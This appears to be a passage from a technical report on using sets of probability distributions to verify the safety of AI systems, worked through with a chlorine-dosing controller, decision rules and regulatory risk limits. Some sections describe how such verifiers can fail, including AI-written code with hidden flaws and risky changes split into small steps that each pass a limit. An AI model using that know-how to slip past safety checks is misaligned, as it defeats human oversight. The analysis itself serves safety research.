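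The obvious remedy is to exclude extreme priors. This works for Rinard's urn. If p must be between 0.00001 and 0.99999, ten green marbles raise the lower probability of "all green" to 0.99999. But Vallinder proves that it fails when the unknown is a rate that could take any value. Suppose the engineers require the prior mean of the harm rate to be between 0.0002 and 0.004, but let the prior's strength, the number of observations it is worth, be as large as one likes. After a million clean runs, a prior with a mean of 0.004 and a strength of a billion gives

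$$\frac{0.004\times10^9}{10^9+10^6}\approx 0.003996.$$

Stronger priors come even closer to 0.004, so the upper probability doesn't change. Limiting the ratio between a beta distribution's two parameters limits only its mean, which Vallinder's own theorem shows is not enough to restore learning. He is therefore mistaken to suggest that limiting the ratio would work.

Bradley caps the strength instead, which works. With a cap of s, the upper probability after n clean runs is 0.004s/(n+s), which falls to the plant's limit of 0.001 when n = 3s. A cap of 1,000 requires 3,000 clean runs, and a cap of 100,000 requires 300,000. Bradley thinks the cap can reflect how much risk of error a person will accept in forming beliefs. That may be acceptable for private opinions, but a verifier would have to justify a choice that can change the amount of testing a hundredfold.

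Another option is to discard any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. It can also depend on how the evidence is grouped. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and a prior assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that one tenth of the marbles are green. The rule keeps this prior if two green draws are reported one at a time, since each had a probability of 0.1, but discards it if they are reported together, since their joint probability was 0.01.

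### Learning from an imperfect detector

Walley's Dirichlet model avoids inertia by fixing the prior's strength, but it assumes that people observe outcomes without error. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) examines *near-ignorance* sets when observations may contain errors. These sets give the vacuous range for some quantities, such as the probability of harm on the next run, but not for all.

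Let f be a continuous function of the unknown rates, and suppose its upper expectation before any data is the largest value f can take. If the likelihood of the data is continuous near the points where f takes that value, and positive at those points, the upper expectation after the data is still that value. The same holds for the lower expectation, with the smallest value in place of the largest. The theorem applies to any near-ignorance set, and the likelihood is positive whenever every observation is possible whatever the true rates are.

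Suppose the plant's harm detector never raises a false alarm but misses one harmful run in 1,000. If every run caused harm, ten runs could still pass without an alarm, with probability 10⁻³⁰. Walley's set includes priors so concentrated near a 100% harm rate that even this evidence barely changes them. The upper probability of harm therefore stays at 1, however many runs pass without an alarm. With a perfect detector and s = 2, the upper probability would fall to 0.001 after 1,998 runs. In Walley's model, it falls below 1 only if the engineers observe at least one result that would be impossible on a harmful run.

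Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians should look for prior assumptions that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. A very weak assumption is enough for the plant. If the engineers exclude only prior means above 0.99 and keep s = 2, the upper probability after 1,998 runs without an alarm is again about 0.001. This remedy failed in Vallinder's example, but it works here because the strength s is fixed. It also requires the engineers to know how often the detector misses harm. If the detector might miss every harmful run, the absence of alarms is not evidence of safety.

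### A verifier that lets nothing run

Critics of guaranteed safe AI make a related objection about computer code. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and the world model can't distinguish a safe program from one with a hidden security flaw. The verifier then gives both the same upper probability of harm, so any limit it applies will allow both or forbid both. A conservative limit would allow no code to run. A world model that could distinguish them might have to be nearly as capable as the system that wrote the code.

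The engineers could respond by narrowing the claim. They can prove that a program stops within a certain number of steps, or never reads a certain file, without predicting what its users will do. This answers the objection for harms they can define in such terms. But the proof still relies on assumptions, such as the hardware working as specified, and a program that never reads the file may do harm in some other way.

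Restricting what the system can do is often more effective. Suppose a mechanical valve limits the flow of chlorine, so that an overdose can happen only if the valve fails, and the probability of that is at most 0.0001 per run under every model in the set, whatever the controller does. Then

$$\overline{P}(\text{overdose})\le\overline{P}(\text{valve fails})\le 0.0001,$$

even if the engineers know nothing about the controller's software. The valve doesn't prevent underdoses, however, and if it is set too low it may cause them. Similarly, a program on a machine with no network connection can't attack other computers over a network, but it also can't do any job that needs one.

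### Harm compared with doing nothing

Even dropping a pencil might have disastrous effects that nobody can completely exclude. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This suggests bounding the harm that an action adds:

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}}\big[p(H\mid\text{act})-p(H\mid\text{do nothing})\big].$$

The verifier has to compare the two options under each model before taking the maximum. Suppose pollution in the river causes harm with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 whatever the plant does, and the controller adds at most 0.0001. Subtracting the lowest risk without the controller from the highest risk with it gives 0.0091. Comparing the options model by model gives the correct answer, 0.0001.

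This removes risks that the action does not affect, but it does not remove the floor, because the share of belief left open to any model could go to one in which acting causes harm and doing nothing prevents it. The engineers need a reason to exclude that model, such as the lack of any plausible way for a pencil to end the world. They are less likely to have such a reason for a new AI system with broad access to other systems.

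*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI, argues that people must work with rough, contested probabilities whenever they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to compare the options, but it doesn't make the probabilities any less rough.

### Reasons for leaving models out

Excluding models is honest if the engineers give reasons that others can check. Rinard derives one kind of reason from comparing how confident we are in different claims. If one urn holds a million marbles, all green except one, and we know nothing about a second urn, we should be more confident of drawing green from the first. Every distribution in the set must therefore give green from the second urn a probability below 0.999999. The engineers might similarly argue that their controller is less likely to cause harm than a machine known to cause it on 99 runs out of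 100. This would justify excluding prior means above 0.99, which is the only exclusion the imperfect detector required.

But such comparisons rarely justify tight limits. An upper limit of 0.99 is far above the plant's limit of 0.001, so the engineers also need data and a defensible cap on the strength of the priors. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) proposes constraints on the set as a whole. Bradley replies that, for beta priors, Moss's condition amounts to capping each prior's strength.

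### Accepting that the answer is unknown

Some defenders of credal sets see nothing wrong with a vacuous bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Walley as saying that vacuous probabilities suit complete ignorance, although they are of little practical use. Bradley agrees, but distinguishes complete ignorance from cases where people know something about the structure of the problem, for example that the order of the runs makes no difference. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues more generally against the demand to always say which of two outcomes is more likely.

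If a verifier can't determine whether a program is safe, it is right to report a bound of 1 rather than an invented small number. But a bound of 1 can also come from careless modelling or loose computation, so the engineers should identify a model that produces it and ask what observation could rule that model out. If they can name one, they know what to test next; otherwise, they will have to change the system or decide without a useful bound.

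### Evidence that a useful set exists

To show that an honest set can be useful in a domain, engineers need evidence that harm rarely comes from outside their models. Past projects can provide it if people built the models in the same way and later found out what went wrong. If n comparable, independent projects had no harm from an unmodelled cause, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of such harm is about 3/n. Three thousand projects would support a limit of 0.001, and three million a limit of 10⁻⁶. This record bounds the product uc, the probability that a safety argument is flawed and catastrophe follows, without separate estimates of u and c. Pump makers might have such a record, but the developer of an AI system more capable than any before it does not.

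Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model's predictions about smaller, more common failures. If the plant's model predicts ten abnormal chlorine readings a year and the engineers see forty, the model is missing something, even if none of the readings was dangerous.

The verifier must also tell dangerous actions from safe ones. To test this, another team could plant flaws in 300 programs, without telling the people who build the world model, and mix these programs with others already proved safe. If the verifier refuses all 300, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most about 1 per cent of flaws of that kind. It should also approve a useful share of the safe programs, because a verifier that refuses everything would catch all 300 flaws too, and the most cautious guardrails in the bandit experiment came close to refusing everything. The result would be weak evidence about flaws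 unlike the planted ones, and an AI system might write flaws that no human team would think to plant.

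## Three rules for deciding with a range of probabilities

Even a well-tested set of models can leave the engineers undecided, because acting may be worthwhile under some of its members and not under others. Suppose a run of the dosing controller gains the plant 1 if there is no harm and loses it 999 if there is, while holding, which means leaving the controller off, gives 0. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of a run is

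$$(1-p)\times 1-p\times 999=1-1000p.$$

The break-even probability is therefore 0.001. Over the credal set, p ranges from 0.0002 if the sensor is accurate to 0.004 if it reads low, so the expected value of a run ranges from +0.8 to −3.0. If the engineers had a single distribution, they would take the option with the higher expected value, but with a set they need another rule.

### The rules, applied to the controller

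Write E_p(d) for the expected value of option d under distribution p. *Γ-maximin* (Γ is a traditional symbol for the set of distributions) judges each option by its lowest expected value:

$$\text{choose the } d \text{ with the highest } \min_{p\in\mathcal{M}}E_p(d).$$

The lowest expected value is −3 for running and 0 for holding, so the engineers hold.

*Maximality* forbids an option only if some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution. It therefore allows d if

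$$\text{for every rival } e \text{ there is a } p\in\mathcal{M} \text{ with } E_p(d)\ge E_p(e).$$

Running is better than holding if the sensor reads true and worse if it reads low, so the engineers may do either.

*E-admissibility* allows d only if it is the best option, or tied for best, under at least one distribution:

$$\text{there is a } p\in\mathcal{M} \text{ with } E_p(d)\ge E_p(e) \text{ for every rival } e.$$

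E-admissibility also allows the engineers to run or hold. It requires a single p that favours d over all its rivals, whereas maximality allows a different p for each rival. The two rules therefore always agree when there are only two options.

### Which axiom to give up

Expected utility theory assumes *completeness*, which means a rational person can rank any two options, even if only as equally good. It also assumes *independence*, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better. Γ-maximin satisfies completeness but not independence, and the reverse is true of maximality and E-admissibility.

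In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if by Γ-maximin over some set of distributions. The axioms require independence only when the third option has a fixed payoff. They also include *uncertainty aversion*, which says that if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, illustrates why this is appealing. A ticket that pays 1 on blue may have no chance of winning, and so may a ticket that pays 1 on yellow. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket to take wins with probability 1/3, however many of the 60 marbles are blue.

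Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, objects that weakening an axiom at most makes such choices permissible and doesn't explain why they are a rational response to not knowing the odds. The best explanation is that Γ-maximin guarantees a minimum expected value. If the true distribution is in the set, the chosen option's expected value is at least the figure the engineers computed, and no other option on the list has a higher guaranteed minimum.

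Walley's case for maximality starts from buying prices. The engineers prefer d to e if they would pay something to swap e for d, which requires the lowest expected value of the difference to be positive:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}}E_p(d-e)>0.$$

The lowest expected value is −3 for swapping holding for running and −0.8 for swapping running for holding. Because both values are negative, the engineers would accept neither swap. On Walley's view, they therefore have no preference between the two options and don't know enough to rank them.

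Levi regards every distribution in the set as permissible, so he requires a choice to be best under at least one of them. This rules out an option that is never best, even if no single alternative beats it under every distribution.

None of the rules exposes its followers to a sure loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that under each rule, the bets that are clearly better than not betting can never add up to a loss in every outcome. We therefore can't use the argument that ruled out contradictory prices to choose between the rules.

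### Six options on one coin

With more than two options, all three rules can give different answers. Troffaes illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, and six options with these payoffs:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Best if the probability of heads is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | above 2/3 |
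| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | below 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | between 0.4 and 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | never |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | never |

Γ-maximin selects option 5. Under every distribution, option 5 is better than option 4 and option 1 is better than option 6, so maximality rules out options 4 and 6 and allows options 1, 2, 3 and 5. E-admissibility allows only options 1, 2 and 3.

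Option 5, the Γ-maximin choice, is thus not best under any distribution in the set, because some other option is worth at least 0.05 more whatever the probability of heads. Which option is better depends on that probability, so a person who doesn't know it can't simply switch, but they can randomise. Taking option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 pays 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than option 5 pays in either case. If such mixtures are available, maximality also rules out option 5, and Γ-maximin selects this mixture, which is tied for best when the probability of heads is exactly 0.4.

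Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever people can mix their options freely and the sets of options and distributions are both closed. Schervish and colleagues extend this to open sets of distributions when there are finitely many options to mix. They also construct a set of distributions, neither open nor closed, for which the rules disagree. Three options tie for best at a single distribution on the edge of this set. Because the set excludes that distribution, one of the three options is never best, but no mixture of the other two beats it at every distribution in the set. A verifier is unlikely to encounter this problem, because limits of the form "at most 0.01" produce closed sets.

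When nobody can randomise, the disagreement about option 5 is real. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley prefers maximality and finds it odd to reject an option because of a mixture that is not on offer. He also thinks that an option allowed on each of two menus should stay allowed when someone combines them. E-admissibility violates this, because it allows option 5 when the only alternative is option 2 or option 3, but not when both are available. A defender of Levi can reply that option 5 is better than option 2 only if the probability of heads is above about 0.41, and better than option 3 only if it is below 0.35. Nobody can hold both opinions at once, so the two permissions together give no reason to choose option 5.

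E-admissibility also takes less computation than maximality. By Troffaes's count, checking n options for E-admissibility takes n linear programs, while maximality takes n² − n slightly smaller ones. For 20 options, that is 20 programs compared with 380.

### Trouble with the worst-case rule

The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 2004 that Γ-maximin fails when people make decisions in sequence, because it can require them to pay to avoid free information. Ann, who would pay not to look at her marked coin, was one example, but there the information widened her range of probabilities. A bet that Bradley describes shows that the same can happen with information that has no bearing on the unknown probability. Someone will roll a fair die and toss a coin of completely unknown bias. The bettor chooses between c and d, and the choice matters only if the die lands odd:

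| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Die even, whichever they chose | £0 | £6 |
| Die odd, with c | £10 | £0 |
| Die odd, with d | £2 | £8 |

If the bettor chooses after seeing the die land odd, the lowest expected value is £0 for c and £2 for d, so Γ-maximin selects d. If the bettor has to choose before the roll, they average over the die, which makes c worth £5 on heads and £3 on tails, and d worth £1 on heads and £7 on tails. The lowest values are now £3 for c and £1 for d, so Γ-maximin selects c, because its payment on heads balances the £6 that an even roll pays on tails. A bettor who foresees switching to d after an odd roll should therefore pay up to £2 to choose before seeing the die, even though the die reveals nothing about the coin.

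Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, add that Γ-maximin can count against its own use. They take Ellsberg's urn, with black in place of blue, and a person who is equally likely to face either of two choices:

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, bet A | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| Choice 1, bet B | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
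| Choice 2, bet C | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| Choice 2, bet D | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

A follower of Γ-maximin takes A in the first choice and D in the second. That strategy pays an average of £5 over the two choices, whatever the colour of the marble. Taking B and C pays an average of £6, again whatever the colour. So if this person uses Γ-maximin to pick a strategy in advance, they will pick B and C, which goes against Γ-maximin in both choices. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a more general result for a wide class of beliefs about which choices will come up.

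One remedy is to apply the rule once, to a complete plan, and have a program carry the plan out. The program then sticks to c after an odd roll, and takes B and C from the urn. Planning ahead also solves the problem with Elga's two bets, which Γ-maximin can require a bettor to decline if they consider each bet separately, as the lecture notes *Choosing from a point of view* point out. But the engineers would have to list the requests that the verifier may receive, which is feasible for a dosing controller and much harder for a general-purpose AI agent. Also, an auditor who looked only at the decision after the odd roll would see that the program kept a bet that may be worth nothing when another was worth at least £2.

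Γ-maximin is not always cautious either. Suppose the engineers add a model in which the river is so polluted that a harm valued at −1,000 is certain whether or not the controller runs. Running still earns 1, so the lowest expected value is now −999 for running and −1,000 for holding. Under Γ-maximin, the engineers therefore run the controller, even though running is worse by 3 if the sensor reads low. In the forum discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities decision*, one participant complains that with wide sets every action looks terrible under a worst-case rule, and almost everything is permissible under maximality. The river example supports the first half of the complaint. The engineers can avoid this mistake by comparing the two options model by model, as they did for added harm, which gives a worst case of −3 for running relative to holding.

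### Choosing among permitted options

Maximality and E-admissibility have the opposite weakness, because a single optimistic model can be enough for them to permit an action. If the engineers considered only models in which the sensor reads low or high, the probability of harm would be at least 0.0035, running would be worth at most −2.5, and both rules would forbid it. If they added the model in which the sensor reads accurately, both rules would permit running, however implausible that model was.

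Bradley answers that allowing an option only means not rejecting it. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu has not said that the remaining dishes are equally good. This is a fair account of what the rules mean, but the engineers still have to decide whether to run the controller, so they need a second criterion.

As Schervish and colleagues note, Levi's theory first keeps the E-admissible options and then compares them by further criteria such as security, which favours the option with the best worst case. With security as the second criterion, the controller should hold, as under Γ-maximin. For Troffaes's coin, the choice is option 3, which is best if the probability of heads is around one half, although its lowest expected value of 2.28 is slightly below option 5's.

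Without a second criterion, people may choose inconsistently. Say the plant can make two kinds of run with the same probability of harm p. An ordinary run is worth 1 − 1000p and an urgent one 2 − 1000p. For each kind considered alone, both rules allow the engineers to make the run or skip it. Suppose they make the ordinary run and skip the urgent one. Doing the reverse would have gained 1 more at the same risk. No single value of p justifies both decisions, since making the ordinary run requires p to be at most 0.001 and skipping the urgent one requires it to be at least 0.002.

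Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the choice a person faces is independent of the state of the world, E-admissibility allows only strategies that follow one distribution from the set throughout. Someone who tosses a coin whenever the rule permits several options will usually not be following a single distribution. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much E-admissibility then differs from the view that a person should have a single probability but may choose which one. In practice it differs very little, so the engineers again have to look for a distribution they can defend.

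### Averages that hide rare disasters

All three rules compare expected values, so they can accept a severe risk if its probability is known and the average result is good. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, therefore combine Γ-maximin with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. If L_d is the loss from option d, their rule in a planning task is to choose the d that minimises

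$$\min_{v}\Big\{v+\frac1\tau\,\max_{q\in\mathcal{M}}E_q\big[\max(L_d-v,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the earlier formula for conditional value-at-risk, with the expected value replaced by its highest value over the credal set.

They test the rule on a simulated car that has to cross a grid. A short route of 8 steps passes through three hazardous cells, each with a 0.1 probability of a crash, so about 27 per cent of drives on it end in one. Its average reward is still 20.4, against 14 for a safe detour of 26 steps. The car plans from a fixed record in which each ordinary cell appears 1,000 times and each hazardous cell between 1 and 50 times. After one clean observation of a hazardous cell, the credal set allows a crash probability of up to 0.85 there, and after twenty, up to 0.09. Löhr and colleagues generated 150 records and drove each planned route 1,000 times:

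| Planner | Result |
|---|---|
| Best average reward, using estimated crash probabilities | Crashed on about 27% of drives |
| Conditional value-at-risk, using estimated crash probabilities | Drove into the hazard while the record showed no crashes |
| Conditional value-at-risk, using the credal set | Never crashed |

The credal set accounts for the difference between the last two planners. The experiment does not show how much conditional value-at-risk adds to the credal set, because no planner combined the set with ordinary expected rewards. Plain Γ-maximin would also have avoided the short route after a single clean observation. But if the crash probability were known to be 0.1, it would take that route for the higher average reward, while the combined rule would still avoid it. The combined rule also needs many clean observations of the safe option. Even with 1,000 for each ordinary cell,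 the worst-case probability of a crash on the detour is 4.6 per cent, and with far fewer the detour would look dangerous too.

A second simulation applies the rule to a choice between sending patients home, treating them for flu and admitting them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a loss of 20, and no other mistake carries a loss above 14. The training data include only about 6 of 120 septic patients with an unusual presentation. Over ten repetitions, the combined rule lowered conditional value-at-risk from 10.2 to 6.7, compared with choosing the lowest average loss under a single estimated distribution, but raised the average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. With a credal set from an ensemble of networks, the same rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at about three times the original average loss. How engineers build the set can therefore matter as much as the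 rule they apply to it. When the training data included 30 of the unusual patients, the single distribution's conditional value-at-risk fell to 7.4.

For the dosing controller, harm either happens or doesn't, so conditional value-at-risk only makes the limit stricter. In the worst tenth of runs, the average value is 1 − 10,000p, so the break-even probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. The engineers would then hold even if they knew the sensor was accurate.

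### A verifier that has to answer yes or no

A verifier can't reply that both options are permissible. If holding is worth 0 under every model, Γ-maximin fits its task, and amounts to refusing any run whose upper probability of harm exceeds 0.001, a fixed limit on harm. If holding has risks of its own, the verifier should approve a run only if

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}}E_p(\text{run}-\text{hold})>0.$$

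This is Walley's condition for preferring to run, with holding as the default when the condition fails.

That default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the controller. Suppose instead that the controller is already in service and the burden is on whoever wants to switch it off. The verifier would then stop it only if holding were better under every model, which requires the *lower* probability of harm to exceed 0.001. That probability is 0.0002, so the controller would keep running, even though the credal set and payoffs are the same as when the verifier refused to run it.

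There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on the operator, who profits from the run and is usually best placed to test the equipment. Doing so also gives the operator a reason to test. If the operator knows nothing about the sensor and the range runs from 0 to 1, a verifier that requires proof of danger lets the controller run. Narrowing the set never adds to the options that maximality or E-admissibility allows, so further tests could only lead the verifier to withdraw permission. A verifier that requires proof of safety refuses at first, so the operator has to test to get permission. The case is weaker when holding is also dangerous, for example during a real shortage of chlorine, because whoever wants to leave the controller off then also bears a burden of proof.

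## Permission thresholds on the upper probability of harm

A verifier that has to answer yes or no can permit an action only if its upper probability of harm is at most a fixed limit τ:

$$\overline{P}(H)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}}p(H)\le\tau.$$

Operations researchers call this a *distributionally robust chance constraint*. An ordinary chance constraint requires a system to stay safe with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent, under one distribution. In the robust version, which the survey *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) reviews, the requirement must hold under every distribution in an ambiguity set 𝓕. If x is a design and S(x) contains the conditions ω in which that design is safe, the constraint is

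$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{F}}P\big(\omega\notin S(x)\big)\le\tau.$$

A verifier checks this for a submitted design, which is easier than the designer's job of finding the cheapest x that passes.

### When the limit agrees with Γ-maximin

Suppose an action gains b if there is no harm and loses L if there is, while doing nothing is worth exactly 0. If harm has probability p, the action's expected value is (1 − p)b − pL, or b − p(b + L). This is lowest at the highest p, so Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, allows the action exactly when

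$$\overline{P}(H)\le\tau=\frac{b}{b+L}.$$

For the dosing controller, with b = 1 and L = 999, this gives the plant's limit of 0.001.

Using a fixed τ therefore assumes a fixed ratio of benefit to loss. If a run gained only 0.01, Γ-maximin would require an upper probability of harm of at most about 0.00001. A verifier that kept the limit at 0.001 could approve such a run with an upper probability of 0.0009, although its expected loss might be almost 0.9. If a run gained 10, the Γ-maximin limit would be about 0.0099, and the same verifier would refuse runs that Γ-maximin allows.

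The rules also disagree if holding is dangerous. Suppose the probability of harm is between 0.0002 and 0.004 if the controller runs, and between 0.001 and 0.006 if it stays off. Both upper probabilities exceed 0.001, so the limit forbids both options, even though the plant must choose one. Γ-maximin chooses running, because its lowest expected value is −3, compared with about −6 for holding.

A verifier that uses a fixed limit needs a fallback for when every option exceeds the limit, such as choosing the option with the lowest upper probability of harm and alerting a person.

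Another remedy is to limit how much an action adds to the probability of harm under each model. If the model that gives 0.004 for running gives 0.001 for holding, running adds 0.003 and is still over the limit.

Many AI developers already judge new models by added risk, according to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but they measure it from different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can climb through small increases. For example, if each of twenty releases raises the yearly probability of harm by 0.0005 over the previous one, every release may pass a threshold on added risk while the total rises by 0.01.

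### The margin that a set requires

Engineers often meet a limit on harm by keeping a margin between the average value of some quantity and its unsafe level. If they know only the mean and variance, the upper probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is 1/(1+k²). Setting this equal to τ gives the margin they need:

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}}.$$

*Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) compares this margin with those that follow from stronger assumptions. The table applies the paper's formulas to a limit of 10⁻⁴. The last column is for chlorine with a mean of 2 milligrams per litre and an unsafe level of 4.

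| What the engineers assume | Margin in standard deviations | Largest standard deviation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance only | 100 | 0.020 |
| Also a single peak | 67 | 0.030 |
| Also symmetry | 47 | 0.042 |
| Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom | 9.2 | 0.22 |
| Normal distribution | 3.7 | 0.54 |

The plant's standard deviation is 0.2, so it passes only if the engineers commit themselves to a particular family of distributions.

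Assuming a single peak cuts the margin by a third, and adding symmetry cuts it by about half in total. These fractions stay the same as the limit gets stricter. Going from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ makes the margin ten times as large with or without these assumptions, whereas the normal margin rises only from 3.7 to 4.8. For very strict limits, engineers therefore need evidence about extreme values, and the best kind is a physical maximum. If the pump cannot push the concentration above 3.9, the upper probability of reaching 4 is zero, whatever the shape of the distribution.

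Roald and colleagues tested the margins on a model of a power grid, using forecast errors recorded in Austria and allowing each line or generator a 10 per cent probability of overload. With the mean-and-variance margin, components operating at their margins exceeded their limits only 0.25 per cent of the time on average, but the grid cost the most to run. With the single-peak margin, the average was 3 per cent. The normal margin came closest to the permitted 10 per cent, although a statistical test rejected normality for most components.

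They suggest assuming a normal distribution if the limit is a guideline, and assuming only that the distribution has a single peak if the operator wants to enforce the limit strictly. The experiment supports this advice for a limit of 0.1, where the margins range only from about 1.1 to 3 standard deviations. It can't support the advice for a limit of 10⁻⁴, which would allow about 0.2 overloads per component in 2,207 samples, too few to test whether the normal margin was large enough.

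### Finding a design that passes

Suppose harm occurs when a weighted sum ωᵀx of uncertain quantities exceeds a level c. If the engineers know the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those quantities, the robust constraint becomes

$$\mu^{\top}x+\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}}\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}x\big\rVert\le c.$$

This constraint has the same margin as before, because the norm is the standard deviation of the sum. It is a *second-order cone* constraint, a convex type that standard software handles efficiently. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves that the same factor applies when the quantities are complex numbers.

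Requiring several conditions to hold at once is much harder, and is NP-hard in general for sets with a known mean and covariance. The survey *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* describes several approximations:

- Engineers can divide τ among the conditions, for example allowing 0.0005 each for overdose and underdose. This is safe but can be too strict.
- They can require the average of the worst share τ of outcomes, which is the conditional value-at-risk, to stay within the safe level. That average is at least as high as the level where the worst share begins, so any design that passes also meets the original constraint. For a single condition with a known mean and covariance, this loses nothing.
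- They can draw many sample conditions and require the design to be safe in all of them. The guarantee then holds only with high probability, and the sample usually has to be very large.

Wasserstein balls make better use of plentiful data than sets based on moments, but finding the best design with them can take exponential time. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) gives exact reformulations for problems in which the limit must hold given what is known on the day, such as staffing a hospital to cover an uncertain workload.

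### Dividing a budget among many actions

A limit on the probability of harm from each action can still allow a high probability of harm over many actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action in their exploding-bandit experiment had a 0.1 probability of causing an explosion, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 0.93. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow each of those actions.

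The upper probability of harm over a whole episode is at most the sum of the upper probabilities for each step, a property called *subadditivity*. A verifier can therefore keep a 25-step episode at or below 0.1 by allowing at most 0.004 per step. If the per-step bound holds whatever has happened so far, the exact limit is 0.0042, so using the sum makes the threshold only slightly stricter than necessary.

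The shares need not be equal. A verifier could start the year with a budget of 0.001, subtract the upper probability of each action it approves, and refuse any action whose upper probability exceeds what remains. Approving an action with an upper probability of 0.0006 would leave 0.0004 for the year's other actions. The total stays within the budget even if later actions depend on earlier results, provided that each bound takes those results into account.

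But adding the upper probabilities of harm for each run can be far too strict if the same unknown factor causes every harm. Suppose the controller has a design flaw with a probability of at most 0.001, and the flaw causes harm on every run. The upper probabilities for 25 runs add up to 0.025, but the upper probability of any harm is still 0.001. A verifier can avoid this error by directly bounding the probability of any harm over the whole series of runs.

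Someone also has to decide whose actions count towards a budget. An AI agent that takes a million actions a day, each with a harm probability of one in a million, causes one harm a day on average. Operators who face only a per-action limit can also split a risky change into ten smaller ones that each pass.

### Limits that regulators use

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* advises makers of large aircraft on how to show that their systems are safe enough. A catastrophic failure should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, though the agency may accept up to three times that. For the next two classes of failure, in decreasing order of severity, the figures are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. If the threshold τ is b/(b+L) and the benefit b is the same for every class, these hundredfold steps imply that the loss L in each class is about a hundred times the loss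 in the next less severe one.

The aviation figure applies to the average number of failures per flight hour that the manufacturer predicts over the life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA also has a worst-case rule that doesn't depend on probabilities. Manufacturers must assume that any single component may fail on any flight, and show that this would not be catastrophic. A group of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so not knowing whether they are independent counts against the design.

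The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, uses guidelines of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactive material. Its guide RG 1.174 also limits how much a change to a plant may increase risk. The agency will consider an increase in core-damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ without a calculation of the total frequency. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the operator must show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The agency does not normally consider larger increases. It also tracks cumulative changes, which makes it harder to get a large increase approved as several small ones.

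An earlier paper, NRC (1997), specifies that the guidelines are to be compared with *mean* estimates. Analysts calculate these as a precise Bayesian would, by putting probability distributions on uncertain failure rates, and sometimes on competing models, and averaging over them.

| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure | A predicted average |
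| US nuclear power | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage | A mean estimate |
| UK nuclear power | A member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ | Estimated risk |
| Frontier AI | Usually a level of capability, with no common probability | Results of capability tests |

Suppose an analyst's distribution for core damage is log-normal, with a mean of 5×10⁻⁵ per year and a 95th percentile ten times the median, or about 1.9×10⁻⁴. The reactor meets the guideline on its mean but would fail if the guideline applied to the 95th percentile. A verifier that applies the 10⁻⁴ limit to an upper probability therefore adopts a stricter rule than the regulator's, and may refuse systems that the regulator would license. The verifier can defend the stricter rule on its merits, but can't cite nuclear practice as precedent for it.

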